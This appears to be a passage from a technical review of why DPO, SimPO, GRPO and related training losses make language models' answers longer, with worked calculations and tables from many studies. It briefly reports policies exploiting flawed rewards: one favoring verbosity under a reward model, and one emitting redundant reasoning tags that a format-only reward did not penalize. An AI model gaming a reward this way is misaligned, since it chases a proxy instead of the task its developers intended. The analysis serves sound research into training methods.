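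Park and colleagues' regularized runs are hard to reconcile with the estimate. In the dialogue example, a length term with α = 0.00064 would account for the whole preference for length. They used 0.01, about sixteen times as much, which should have made answers much shorter than the reference model's, but answers still grew slightly. Stopping too early can't explain this, because with such a large α even the first update should favor shorter answers. DPO evidently pushed toward length more strongly than the average gap implies, possibly because the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens.

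Another reason is the effect of the loss on the stop token. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained models to prefer reference answers to the models' own answers. About two thirds of the models' answers were factually correct and differed from the references mainly in style, so they reversed the preference in those pairs. They weighted the reversed pairs so that the effects of style would cancel out at the start of training. But making the reference answers less likely also made their stop tokens less likely, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly, so they had to exclude the stop token from the loss. A single token per response can therefore cause large changes in length, even when the average effect of style is balanced.

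Rebalancing the data has also done little to shorten answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting the Qwen3 models for corporate use in Russian. In a test of the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO lengthened answers to a set of difficult prompts from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Rebalancing the pairs to favor shorter preferred answers reduced this only to 2,010. The researchers blame a reward model that gave verbose answers higher scores. When they switched to GRPO with that model's score as the only reward, the policy began to ask itself extra questions and answer them.

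In Moya and colleagues' analysis, a length preference can arise even without an average gap in length, if differences in length correlate with differences in quality. This correlation can favor either longer or shorter answers, so it doesn't explain why DPO so often lengthens them. Both the gap and the correlation are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from it removes neither.

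As a remedy, they propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in features such as length, and choosing each winner at random. If a dataset contains as many ties as ordinary pairs, with a similar spread of lengths, the average length gap halves while the average squared gap stays about the same, so the weight on length also halves.

In *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the ties with the largest differences in implicit reward worked best. In one experiment, the preferred responses usually had more emojis than the rejected ones during training, but fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen this way, a small Llama model picked the better response 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for randomly chosen ties. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment did not measure response length.

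### How repeated rounds amplify the growth

Developers often run DPO in several rounds, collecting new answers from the latest policy each time. In Chen and colleagues' method, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a new preference pair. The current policy then becomes the reference model for the next round.

In this setting, the correlation between implicit reward and length makes answers longer, whatever produced it originally, because the ranking carries it into the preference data for the next round of training. In the first new round, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters (roughly 250 tokens) longer than rejected ones. The dataset used for the original DPO training had almost no such gap. Replacing the reference model also weakens the restraint on length, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy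 close to its latest version instead of the original model.

To correct the ranking, Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character from the implicit reward. They chose the penalty that brought the average length gap closest to zero, which left a gap of −21 characters. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Before the new round, the raw win rate was 10.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

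| Training pairs | Length penalty | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| New pairs only | Fitted | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| New pairs only | Twice the fitted value | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half new, half original | None | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half new, half original | Fitted | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
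| Half new, half original | Twice the fitted value | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

The comparison changes only how the pairs are ranked, so it shows that the length gap in the new pairs contributed to the longer answers. Mixing in the original data shortened the answers only when there was also a penalty. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter but lowered both win rates, so some of the length was useful.

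*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked answer length over three rounds of training, with an external reward model ranking the answers. Without a length penalty, answers grew rapidly and ended almost three times as long as GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate was then 12%, far below the raw win rate. With a penalty, length did not increase significantly. Since the rankings came from an external model, growth over repeated rounds doesn't depend on a flaw specific to the implicit reward. Any ranking that favors length can cause it, because each round starts from the longer answers that the previous one produced.

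## Does DPO's sum over tokens add a length bias of its own?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trace part of the growth in response length under DPO to the loss itself, so the average gap in length between preferred and rejected responses doesn't explain all of it. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, a longer response has more terms to add.

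Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a preferred response by 0.02 and leaves the rejected response unchanged. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2 if the preferred response has 100 tokens, and 0.8 if it has 400. Lu and colleagues call the larger margin overestimated, because extra tokens don't make a response better. They argue that DPO also underestimates short, good responses, and that the overestimated pairs dominate training and make the policy verbose. *SteadyThought* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, gives the same reason for averaging the reward over tokens.

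### Is the larger margin an error?

A gain of 0.02 in log-probability per token makes the 100-token response e² ≈ 7 times as likely as before, and the 400-token response e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as likely. The implicit reward measures this change, so the larger margin is correct by DPO's own derivation and is excessive only if read as a measure of quality.

The direction of any error also depends on how training changes both responses. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If every token in both gains 0.02, the margin is 0.6, even though the gain per token is equal. If every token instead loses 0.02, the margin is −0.6, and DPO underestimates the preferred response. The second case is realistic, since Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that preference training may widen the margin without making preferred responses more likely.

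### An inflated margin lowers a pair's weight

If an overestimated reward inflated the margin m, the pair would have less influence, because its weight, β × σ(−m), shrinks as m grows. In the first example, σ(−m) is 0.45 for the 100-token response and 0.31 for the 400-token one. Lu and colleagues describe the margin itself as the weight, which would reverse the effect, but their appendix gives the correct formula.

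The argument has to rest instead on the number of token gradients. The update adds one gradient per token, so a long response can have a larger effect on the model's weights. Meng and colleagues and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference training, both make this argument. If all token gradients are equally large and point in the same direction, the 400-token response has an effect of 400 × 0.31 = 124, compared with 100 × 0.45 = 45 for the 100-token response. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the token count, and the long response has just 1.4 times the effect of the short one.

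The advantage of long responses also shrinks during training, from its greatest at the start, when every pair has the same weight. If the tokens' gradients are aligned and the gain is 0.02 per token, the total gradient is largest for a response of about 640 tokens, because beyond that length the pair's weight falls faster than the token count rises. When the gain reaches 0.1 per token, the peak is at about 130 tokens.

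But a stronger pull from long responses isn't necessarily a pull toward length. A long rejected response has just as many token gradients as a long preferred one, and they push in the opposite direction. A simple model makes this precise. If a policy stops after each token with probability q, a response of T tokens has the log-probability

(T − 1) log(1 − q) + log q

The gradient of this expression with respect to the log-odds of stopping is 1 − qT. The first update therefore changes the log-odds in proportion to

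(1 − q|w|) − (1 − q|l|) = −q(|w| − |l|)

Averaged over all pairs, this is zero if preferred and rejected responses have the same mean length. In this model, the sum passes on a length gap in the data but doesn't create a bias without one. In real models, the probability of stopping depends on the text so far, and the pairs' weights differ after the first update, so a bias could still arise later.

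Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation. They find that the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. They infer that DPO strongly favors raising the probability of long preferred responses, since long responses have tiny probabilities. But training changes the model's parameters, and a given change in the parameters moves a response's probability in proportion to that probability. The two factors cancel, so both responses in a pair get the same weight, β × σ(−m).

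### Down-sampling the longer response

Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, equalizes the number of terms in the two sums. For a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100, SamPO sums over 100 randomly chosen tokens from the preferred response and all 100 from the rejected one. The model still processes both responses in full. In the example with a gain of 0.02 per token, the margin would be 0.2 instead of 0.8.

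To test their explanation, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. The preferred response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 on each subset and tracked the implicit reward on a common test set. The reward developed much as it did with the full dataset when the preferred responses were longer. When they were shorter, it collapsed under DPO but not under SamPO. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 49.7.

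| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The two subsets probably differ in their prompts and mistakes as well as in length, because a shorter response may win mainly when the longer one contains errors or misses the question. The collapse in reward is also ambiguous. Preferred responses in UltraFeedback are usually longer, so a policy that has learned to prefer short responses should give the preferred responses in the test set a lower implicit reward, whatever its loss function.

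Comparing DPO with SamPO on the same subset avoids these problems and shows that the full sum did serious damage when preferred responses were shorter. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, DPO scored 6.0 and SamPO scored 33.9. One possible reason is that DPO lowers the probabilities of more tokens than it raises when the rejected response is longer. But the comparison doesn't include response length, so it is evidence of damage to the model, not of a length bias. SamPO also did no better than the starting model on this subset.

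Lu and colleagues did measure length after training on the full dataset. DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers on AlpacaEval 2 from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO lengthened them to 339, so about 70% of the growth remained. The length-controlled win rate was 15.0% with DPO and 17.6% with SamPO. DPO barely changed the average length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, from 421 to 422 tokens, although the loss contains the same sum. SamPO shortened them to 375.

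Results for the small model Pythia 2.8B were mixed. In dialogues, answers averaged 250 tokens with DPO, close to the limit of 256, and 113 with SamPO. SamPO's summaries, however, were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54. In a separate test of quality, human annotators accepted 78% of the answers from a 72-billion-parameter model trained with SamPO and 72% of those from the same model trained with DPO.

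### Averaging over tokens

Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability of a response's tokens as the reward:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Besides averaging over tokens, SimPO drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of how to combine such changes, lists all three as differences from DPO. Comparing SimPO with DPO therefore can't isolate the effect of averaging. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of four settings, by up to 26%, but its length-controlled win rate was higher in all four.

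Summing log-probabilities over tokens in SimPO, instead of averaging them, made answers on AlpacaEval 2 26% longer in one setting and 6% shorter in another. These results are little evidence about DPO's sum, because SimPO has no reference model. Its sum of raw log-probabilities becomes more negative with every token, so training has to raise the probability of a long preferred response a great deal before it scores higher than a shorter rejected one. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes most of this disadvantage.

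Meng and colleagues also ran a more informative test, adding only the averaging to DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on preference data with a strong length bias, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on data in which preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths. One would expect this pattern if the sum passes on a length gap in the data but doesn't create one. But the two settings also differed in starting model and in how the responses were produced, and the comparison covers win rates, not answer lengths.

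The theoretical drawback of averaging is that it abandons the objective from which DPO is derived. In that derivation, the term β log Z(x) cancels because β is the same for both responses. Averaging replaces β with β/|y|, which differs between responses of different lengths, so the loss no longer corresponds to maximizing a reward with a fixed KL penalty. *Limite 1B* used averaged DPO with β = 5, which is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token response but only 0.01 for a 500-token one.

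Averaging can even favor long responses. With averaging, a gain of 0.02 per token earns the same reward at any length, although that gain makes a 400-token response 3,000 times as likely and a 100-token response only 7 times as likely. This may help explain why SimPO's answers were often longer than DPO's. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) makes the related argument that averaging maximizes the reward per token at the expense of the total reward. Adding averaging to that paper's method, which gives some tokens more weight than others, significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

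Down-sampling also departs from the objective, because on average it multiplies the longer response's sum by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over each response's tokens and then multiplying by the mean length of the pair, which keeps rewards on roughly their original scale. With this method, Tulu 2's answers were shorter than with SamPO, at 283 tokens, but its length-controlled win rate was lower, at 14.5%.

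Park and colleagues' length margin doesn't have this problem, because they derived it by adding a fixed penalty per token to the original objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an analysis of methods for removing biases from rewards, likewise distinguishes this penalty from SimPO's averaging, which it classifies as a reweighting by length.

### How much growth remains without the full sum?

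Liu, Bai and colleagues compared these remedies on six models trained on UltraFeedback. They also tested their own method, LD-DPO, which reduces the contribution of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | DPO | Length margin | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B Base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
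| Llama2-13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B Base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

SamPO gives both responses the same number of terms, yet about 60% of DPO's length growth remained on average. About as much remained with SimPO. If the unequal number of terms were the main cause, SamPO should have removed most of the growth. A preference for length in the data could explain the remaining growth, because preferred responses are still longer after down-sampling.

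After training with the length margin, answers were shorter than before training in five of the six models. With LD-DPO, they were shorter in all six. These results don't identify the cause of the growth, since a strong enough correction can offset growth from any source. LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for every model, though the researchers tried ten settings of its discount.

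Another comparison suggests that the sum does contribute. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) added SamPO's down-sampling to both DPO and SimPO, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. DPO's answers became 16% shorter, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9% to 22.4%. The length of SimPO's answers changed by less than 1%, and its win rate barely changed. This is what we would expect if down-sampling works by removing the effect of the sum, because SimPO's averaging already removes it.

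However, removing the sum doesn't make training neutral to length. In one of Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions about stories, and the rejected response was longer in at least 98% of the training pairs. The starting model's answers averaged 28 words. DPO cut the average to 15, and SamPO cut it to 2, leaving only the answer itself. The researchers suggest that SamPO left the model with no incentive to state its reasons, but they didn't test this explanation.

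Doubling DPO's learning rate raised the average answer length from 15 words to 223, and only 64% of the answers had a valid format. An overestimated reward for long preferred responses can't explain this growth, because the preferred response was almost always the shorter one.

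## Does dividing each response's loss by its length make GRPO-trained models write more?

Critics of DPO say it produces long answers because it sums over tokens, and many recommend averaging instead. Standard GRPO already averages over the tokens of each response, but Liu, Chen and colleagues blame that averaging for long responses, especially incorrect ones.

### The division in the GRPO objective

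In a group of G responses to one prompt, let response i have Tᵢ tokens and a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then maximizes

average over prompts and groups of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) Aᵢ)

Here ρᵢₜ is the same probability ratio as in PPO, and clip(ρᵢₜ) keeps it within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first update on a batch every ratio is 1, so the gradient for one group is

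(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/Tᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i)

The exact gradient of expected reward does not contain the factor 1/Tᵢ. *VL Norm* (2025), a study of such normalizations, explains that dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating an update, because the variance of a response's gradient grows linearly with its length.

Suppose a group contains four responses, one correct and one incorrect at 100 tokens, and one correct and one incorrect at 1,000 tokens. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by length gives each token the following weight.

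| Response | Length | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +0.010 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Incorrect | 100 | −0.010 |
| Incorrect | 1,000 | −0.001 |

The update reinforces each token of the short correct response ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, which favors brevity in correct answers. Among incorrect answers, it discourages each token of the long response least. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that this pushes the policy toward longer responses when it is wrong.

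In a simplified calculation, the four responses are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. An update changes each one's log-probability by 20 times its weight per token, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The mean length of correct responses falls from 550 to 510 tokens, while that of incorrect responses rises from 550 to 590. The overall mean barely changes, from 550 to 546. If all four responses had weights of equal size, all three means would stay at 550. The clearest sign of the division would therefore be a widening gap in length between incorrect and correct responses, whether or not responses grow longer overall.

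Some researchers expect the net effect to depend on accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard training sets, where most responses are incorrect, the division favors longer responses until the model can solve most of the questions. Liu, Yin and colleagues also link low accuracy to longer responses, but add that correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the bias is "not very significant".

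This balance follows from how GRPO computes advantages. In a group of 16 with 4 correct responses, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages total 4 × 1.73 = 6.9 for the correct responses and 12 × (−0.58) = −6.9 for the incorrect ones. If correct and incorrect responses have the same distribution of lengths, the two effects on overall length cancel at any accuracy.

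The division can still lengthen responses when some incorrect responses are very short. Suppose both correct responses have 500 tokens, and the incorrect ones have 100 and 1,000. In the same calculation, the mean length rises from 525 to 542 tokens, because the short incorrect response loses far more probability than the long one. With weights of equal size, the mean would fall slightly, because the incorrect responses are longer on average.

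*Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way to reward correct steps within wrong answers, derives that GRPO encourages longer responses only when correct responses are longer than incorrect ones. It concludes that a model can't exploit length alone. This rule fits a loss in which every token carries the full advantage of its response. The rule doesn't hold in the example with the short failure, because dividing by length changes how much each token counts.

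### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected loss called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by Tᵢ, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The constant affects the size of the gradient but doesn't favor any length. Lambert points out that a long response still contributes more gradient in total because it has more tokens, but this is also true of the exact gradient. The new advantage equals, up to a constant factor, that of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an older method that compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group.

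The researchers compared the two losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. They trained it with verifiable rewards on problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions.

Response length rose along with reward under both losses. When the reward gains slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model's incorrect answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, and its reasoning performance did not decline.

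A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, as they had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

The early growth under Dr. GRPO can't come from length division, because its loss doesn't divide by length. The late growth under GRPO is better evidence for the bias, since responses became longer while the reward barely improved. Incorrect answers were also shorter under Dr. GRPO, which fits the predicted mechanism.

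However, the comparison also removes division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages when half of a group is correct and multiplies them by about 4 when only 1 of 16 responses is correct. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on very hard and very easy questions. If longer attempts succeed more often on the hard ones, this weighting could lengthen responses even without length division. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, dividing by the standard deviation made responses grow faster and stay longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues' two main comparisons therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from length division alone.

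### The same division in PPO code

The division is not specific to GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source projects and found that all five divided it by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't.

| Project | Divides the PPO loss by response length |
|---|---|
| trl | Yes |
| OpenRLHF | Yes |
| verl | Yes |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes |

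The practice of dividing each response's loss by its length predates GRPO's publication. The researchers speculate that developers carried it over from pretraining, where they pack text into sequences of fixed length. Averaging the loss over a sequence then means dividing by a constant, which is harmless. In reinforcement learning, response length varies, so the same division changes the relative weight of responses.

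SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with PPO instead of GRPO, but their code also divided each response's loss by its length. Their results therefore don't show that the growth is independent of this division.

Knowing which library a study used isn't enough to tell which loss it used. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging over all tokens in a group as the default in verl, but Liu, Chen and colleagues had listed verl among the projects that divide by response length.

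### Changing only the division

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They compared length division with token aggregation, changing only how the loss is averaged over tokens. Both versions divided the advantages by the standard deviation and had no KL penalty. Each batch was used for only one update, so clipping had no effect.

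The length gap between correct and incorrect responses is the difference between their mean lengths, divided by the overall mean length. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, length division produced a large gap, with incorrect responses much longer than correct ones, and training became unstable. Training with length division was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's outputs.

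During the first ten steps, the lengths of responses to the same prompt varied more for the Qwen3 model, with a standard deviation of 110% of the mean, compared with 45% for the distilled model. Dividing by length is almost the same as dividing by a constant when all responses to a prompt have similar lengths, but if the lengths differ tenfold, so do the weights. The bias should therefore be strongest in base models whose responses vary widely in length, and weak in models that already write long responses consistently.

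The Qwen3 result is the most direct evidence that length division affects incorrect answers, but the long failures may have come from unstable training rather than a steady push toward length. Another method in the study, DRPO, also averages over each response's tokens and showed the same large gap and instability. This suggests that the division is the common cause, but DRPO also gives short correct responses extra weight, which could widen the gap by itself.

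Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the *Ring-Zero* experiment described earlier, responses grew markedly under token aggregation and stayed flat under length division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to suspect token aggregation and switch to length division if responses grow while accuracy stays flat.

The guide's explanation is mistaken, however, because token aggregation gives every token of a wrong answer the same penalty, whatever the answer's length. The effect the guide describes, in which a long wrong answer's penalty is spread thinly over many tokens, occurs under length division. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed length division for that reason. The advice may still work in some setups, as *Ring-Zero* suggests, because token aggregation gives long correct answers more total weight.

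### Training on only correct or only incorrect responses

If the bias comes mainly from incorrect responses, leaving them out of training should prevent it. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One only raised the probability of correct responses, and the other also lowered the probability of incorrect ones, giving both kinds a fixed weight of 0.5.

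On test puzzles, correct answers grew slightly longer under GRPO and under the method that trained on both correct and incorrect responses. Incorrect answers under these two methods first became shorter, then substantially longer. When the model trained only on correct responses, its correct answers stayed about the same length, and its incorrect answers remained about as long as the correct ones.

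Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to spreading the advantage evenly over all tokens, combined with scaling by length. But their experiment changed which responses the model learned from, and no run learned from incorrect responses without the division. It therefore shows that learning from incorrect responses contributed to the growth, but not whether the division did. Responses also grew in the other Countdown study when the model was trained on negative advantages alone. An update against an incorrect response also makes its stop token less likely, which could lengthen responses under any weighting.

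The comparison of incorrect answers has another weakness, because the methods failed on different puzzles. The model trained with GRPO solved 71% of the test puzzles, compared with 66% for the model trained on both correct and incorrect responses and 54% for the model trained on correct responses alone. The puzzles that GRPO still got wrong were probably harder on average, and harder puzzles may lead to longer attempts. Incorrect answers could therefore have become longer partly because easier puzzles, which had shorter failed attempts, were no longer among the failures.

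Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, also separated correct from incorrect responses. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, calculated the advantages in the usual way, and then removed one kind of response or the other before the update. They repeated the experiment with the Dr. GRPO loss. Training capped responses at 8,192 tokens.

The study doesn't report response lengths for this experiment, but its accuracy results provide an indirect measure. The researchers tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that often needs more than 8,192 tokens should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of competition problems.

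| Responses used in training | Loss function | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 9.58 | 10.39 |
| Correct and incorrect | GRPO | 4.32 | 2.96 |
| Correct only | GRPO | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Incorrect only | GRPO | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Correct only | Dr. GRPO | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Incorrect only | Dr. GRPO | 4.90 | 4.24 |

Under GRPO, the model trained on incorrect responses lost more accuracy than the one trained on correct responses, which suggests that the first model wrote longer answers. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, narrowed this difference from 1.51 to 1.20 points on AIME and from 2.35 to 1.68 on AMC, so most of it remained. These are small changes on benchmarks of 30 and 83 problems, so they could partly be noise.

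Training on incorrect responses alone also left the model less dependent on long answers than it was at the start, probably because of the 8,192-token limit. Responses that hit the limit without giving an answer counted as incorrect, so the update discouraged them. Dividing the loss by length weakens this discouragement per token but doesn't reverse it, and in this model the remaining discouragement was evidently enough to make answers fit the limit more often.

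### How much longer do incorrect answers become?

Two studies give lengths in tokens, and both suggest a small effect. In the first, *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The R2PO method adds a small output layer that makes the training responses more varied, then removes it after training. They compared answers to the first 100 test problems from three models: one from early in GRPO training (step 100), one from later in GRPO training, and one trained with R2PO. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

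| Answers | GRPO at step 100 | GRPO later in training | R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 211.61 | 211.95 | 204.12 |
| Incorrect | 281.22 | 295.28 | 281.59 |

Under GRPO, incorrect answers grew by 14 tokens, or 5%, while correct ones barely changed. Length division predicts longer incorrect answers, but it also predicts shorter correct ones, which the study did not find. The study's 3-billion-parameter model solved about 81% of GSM8K problems with GRPO, so 14 extra tokens in each incorrect answer raise the overall mean by only about 3 tokens. The study limited this model's sequences to 512 tokens in training, which may have restrained the growth.

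Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to dividing each response's loss by its length. But R2PO trains its main policy with the same GRPO loss, including the division, and its incorrect answers were no longer than those of the early GRPO model. The division was evidently not enough to make incorrect answers longer.

A flaw in the reward is another possible explanation. The training reward checked only that the response contained the required formatting tags, so it didn't penalize repeated blocks of reasoning. The share of the GRPO model's responses with redundant tags rose from 0.1% at step 100 to 47% at step 3,000. The evaluation was stricter and accepted only one set of tags, so it may have marked some of these responses as incorrect, which would have raised the average length of incorrect responses.

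The second study, *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), adds a training signal that penalizes long, low-reward responses more heavily. On AIME 2025, incorrect answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 748 tokens with GRPO and 739 with this method. On AMC 2023, the averages for a 7-billion-parameter model were 781 and 759. The extra penalty therefore shortened incorrect answers by only 1% to 3%. The method still divides each response's loss by its length, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the bias.

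Length can also grow more than this without accuracy improving. In *ERR+* (2026), a study of efficient reasoning, GRPO lengthened answers to MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, by 19%, from 6,266 to 7,440 tokens, while accuracy went from 51.7% to 51.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, length rose by 5% and accuracy rose from 27.8% to 29.3%. A bias in the loss could explain the MMLU-STEM result, but the study has no matching run without length division. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to reason longer on its training problems, where it helped, and then did the same on questions where it didn't.

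Growth as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's is much harder to attribute to dividing the loss by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared that model with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The table gives mean response lengths in characters, excluding responses that the token limit cut off.

| Responses | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
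| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Incorrect responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. If dividing by length had caused most of the growth by favoring short correct answers and long incorrect ones, this ratio should have risen. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also solved most of the questions the base model had missed, so its remaining failures probably came from harder questions, which should also have raised the ratio.

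The same weights produce correct and incorrect answers, so a model that learned to write longer incorrect answers could have started writing longer correct ones too. But dividing by length also favors shorter correct answers, and the carryover from incorrect answers would have had to overcome that pressure to make correct ones eight times as long.

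## Can any weighting of long and short responses be neutral?

A neutral weighting would have no effect of its own on response length. To judge whether length division or any alternative meets this standard, we need to separate what an update does to earn more reward from what the weighting adds. Schwab derives this split for length division. With T for a response's length, R for its reward, and a baseline equal to the expected reward, the average update is

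(mean of 1/T) × ∇(mean of R) + ∇(covariance of 1/T and R)

This rearranges the formula in the first section, which had separate terms for the reward and the baseline. The first term is the exact gradient of expected reward multiplied by a positive number, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The covariance in the second term is positive when short responses succeed more often than long ones, and the update pushes it upward. It can rise because correct responses get shorter or incorrect ones get longer, even if neither change raises the success rate. If all responses have the same length, 1/T doesn't vary and the second term is zero.

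### Length division alone creates no drift

If a coin flip decides each reward, the exact gradient and the first term are both zero. The covariance is also zero under every policy, so the second term is too. Length division gives the tokens of long responses less weight, but it does so equally for successes and failures, and their contributions cancel on average at every length.

The same is true of GRPO. Its baseline includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't create a drift either, because each response's average advantage is still zero when rewards are random.

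The result does require an accurate baseline for each prompt. If every response to a prompt succeeds with probability p and the baseline is b, the average update is

(p − b) × ∇(mean of 1/T)

A baseline that is too high therefore lengthens responses, and one that is too low shortens them. This affects methods that sample one response per prompt and share a baseline across the batch, such as FlashREINFORCE, which Schwab discusses. If the shared baseline is 0.5, training on prompts the model solves 90% of the time pushes it toward shorter responses, and training on prompts it solves 10% of the time pushes it toward longer ones. GRPO avoids this by estimating a separate baseline for each prompt.

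### When success depends on length

In practice, success usually varies with length, and dividing by length then has an effect. In the following example, which uses invented numbers and a calculation that isn't from Schwab's paper, 80% of responses are short, with 100 tokens, and are correct 70% of the time. The other 20% are long, with 1,000 tokens, and are correct 30% of the time. The expected reward is 0.62, which gives these weights.

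| Response | Share of responses | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 56% | +0.38 | +0.00380 |
| Short, incorrect | 24% | −0.62 | −0.00620 |
| Long, correct | 6% | +0.38 | +0.00038 |
| Long, incorrect | 14% | −0.62 | −0.00062 |

If the four probabilities can move freely, as in the previous section's simplified calculation, a very small step changes the mean length by the following amounts, in relative units.

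| Part of the update | Change in mean length |
|---|---|
| Reward term | −0.472 |
| Division term | +0.311 |
| Total | −0.161 |

The reward term shortens responses because short ones are more often correct. The division term cancels about two thirds of that effect, so responses still get shorter, but more slowly.

The mean length of incorrect responses rises by 1.17, while that of correct responses falls by 0.27. Without length division, neither would change, and the overall mean would fall only because correct responses, which are shorter on average, become more common. A researcher who looked only at incorrect responses would see length increase even though the overall mean falls.

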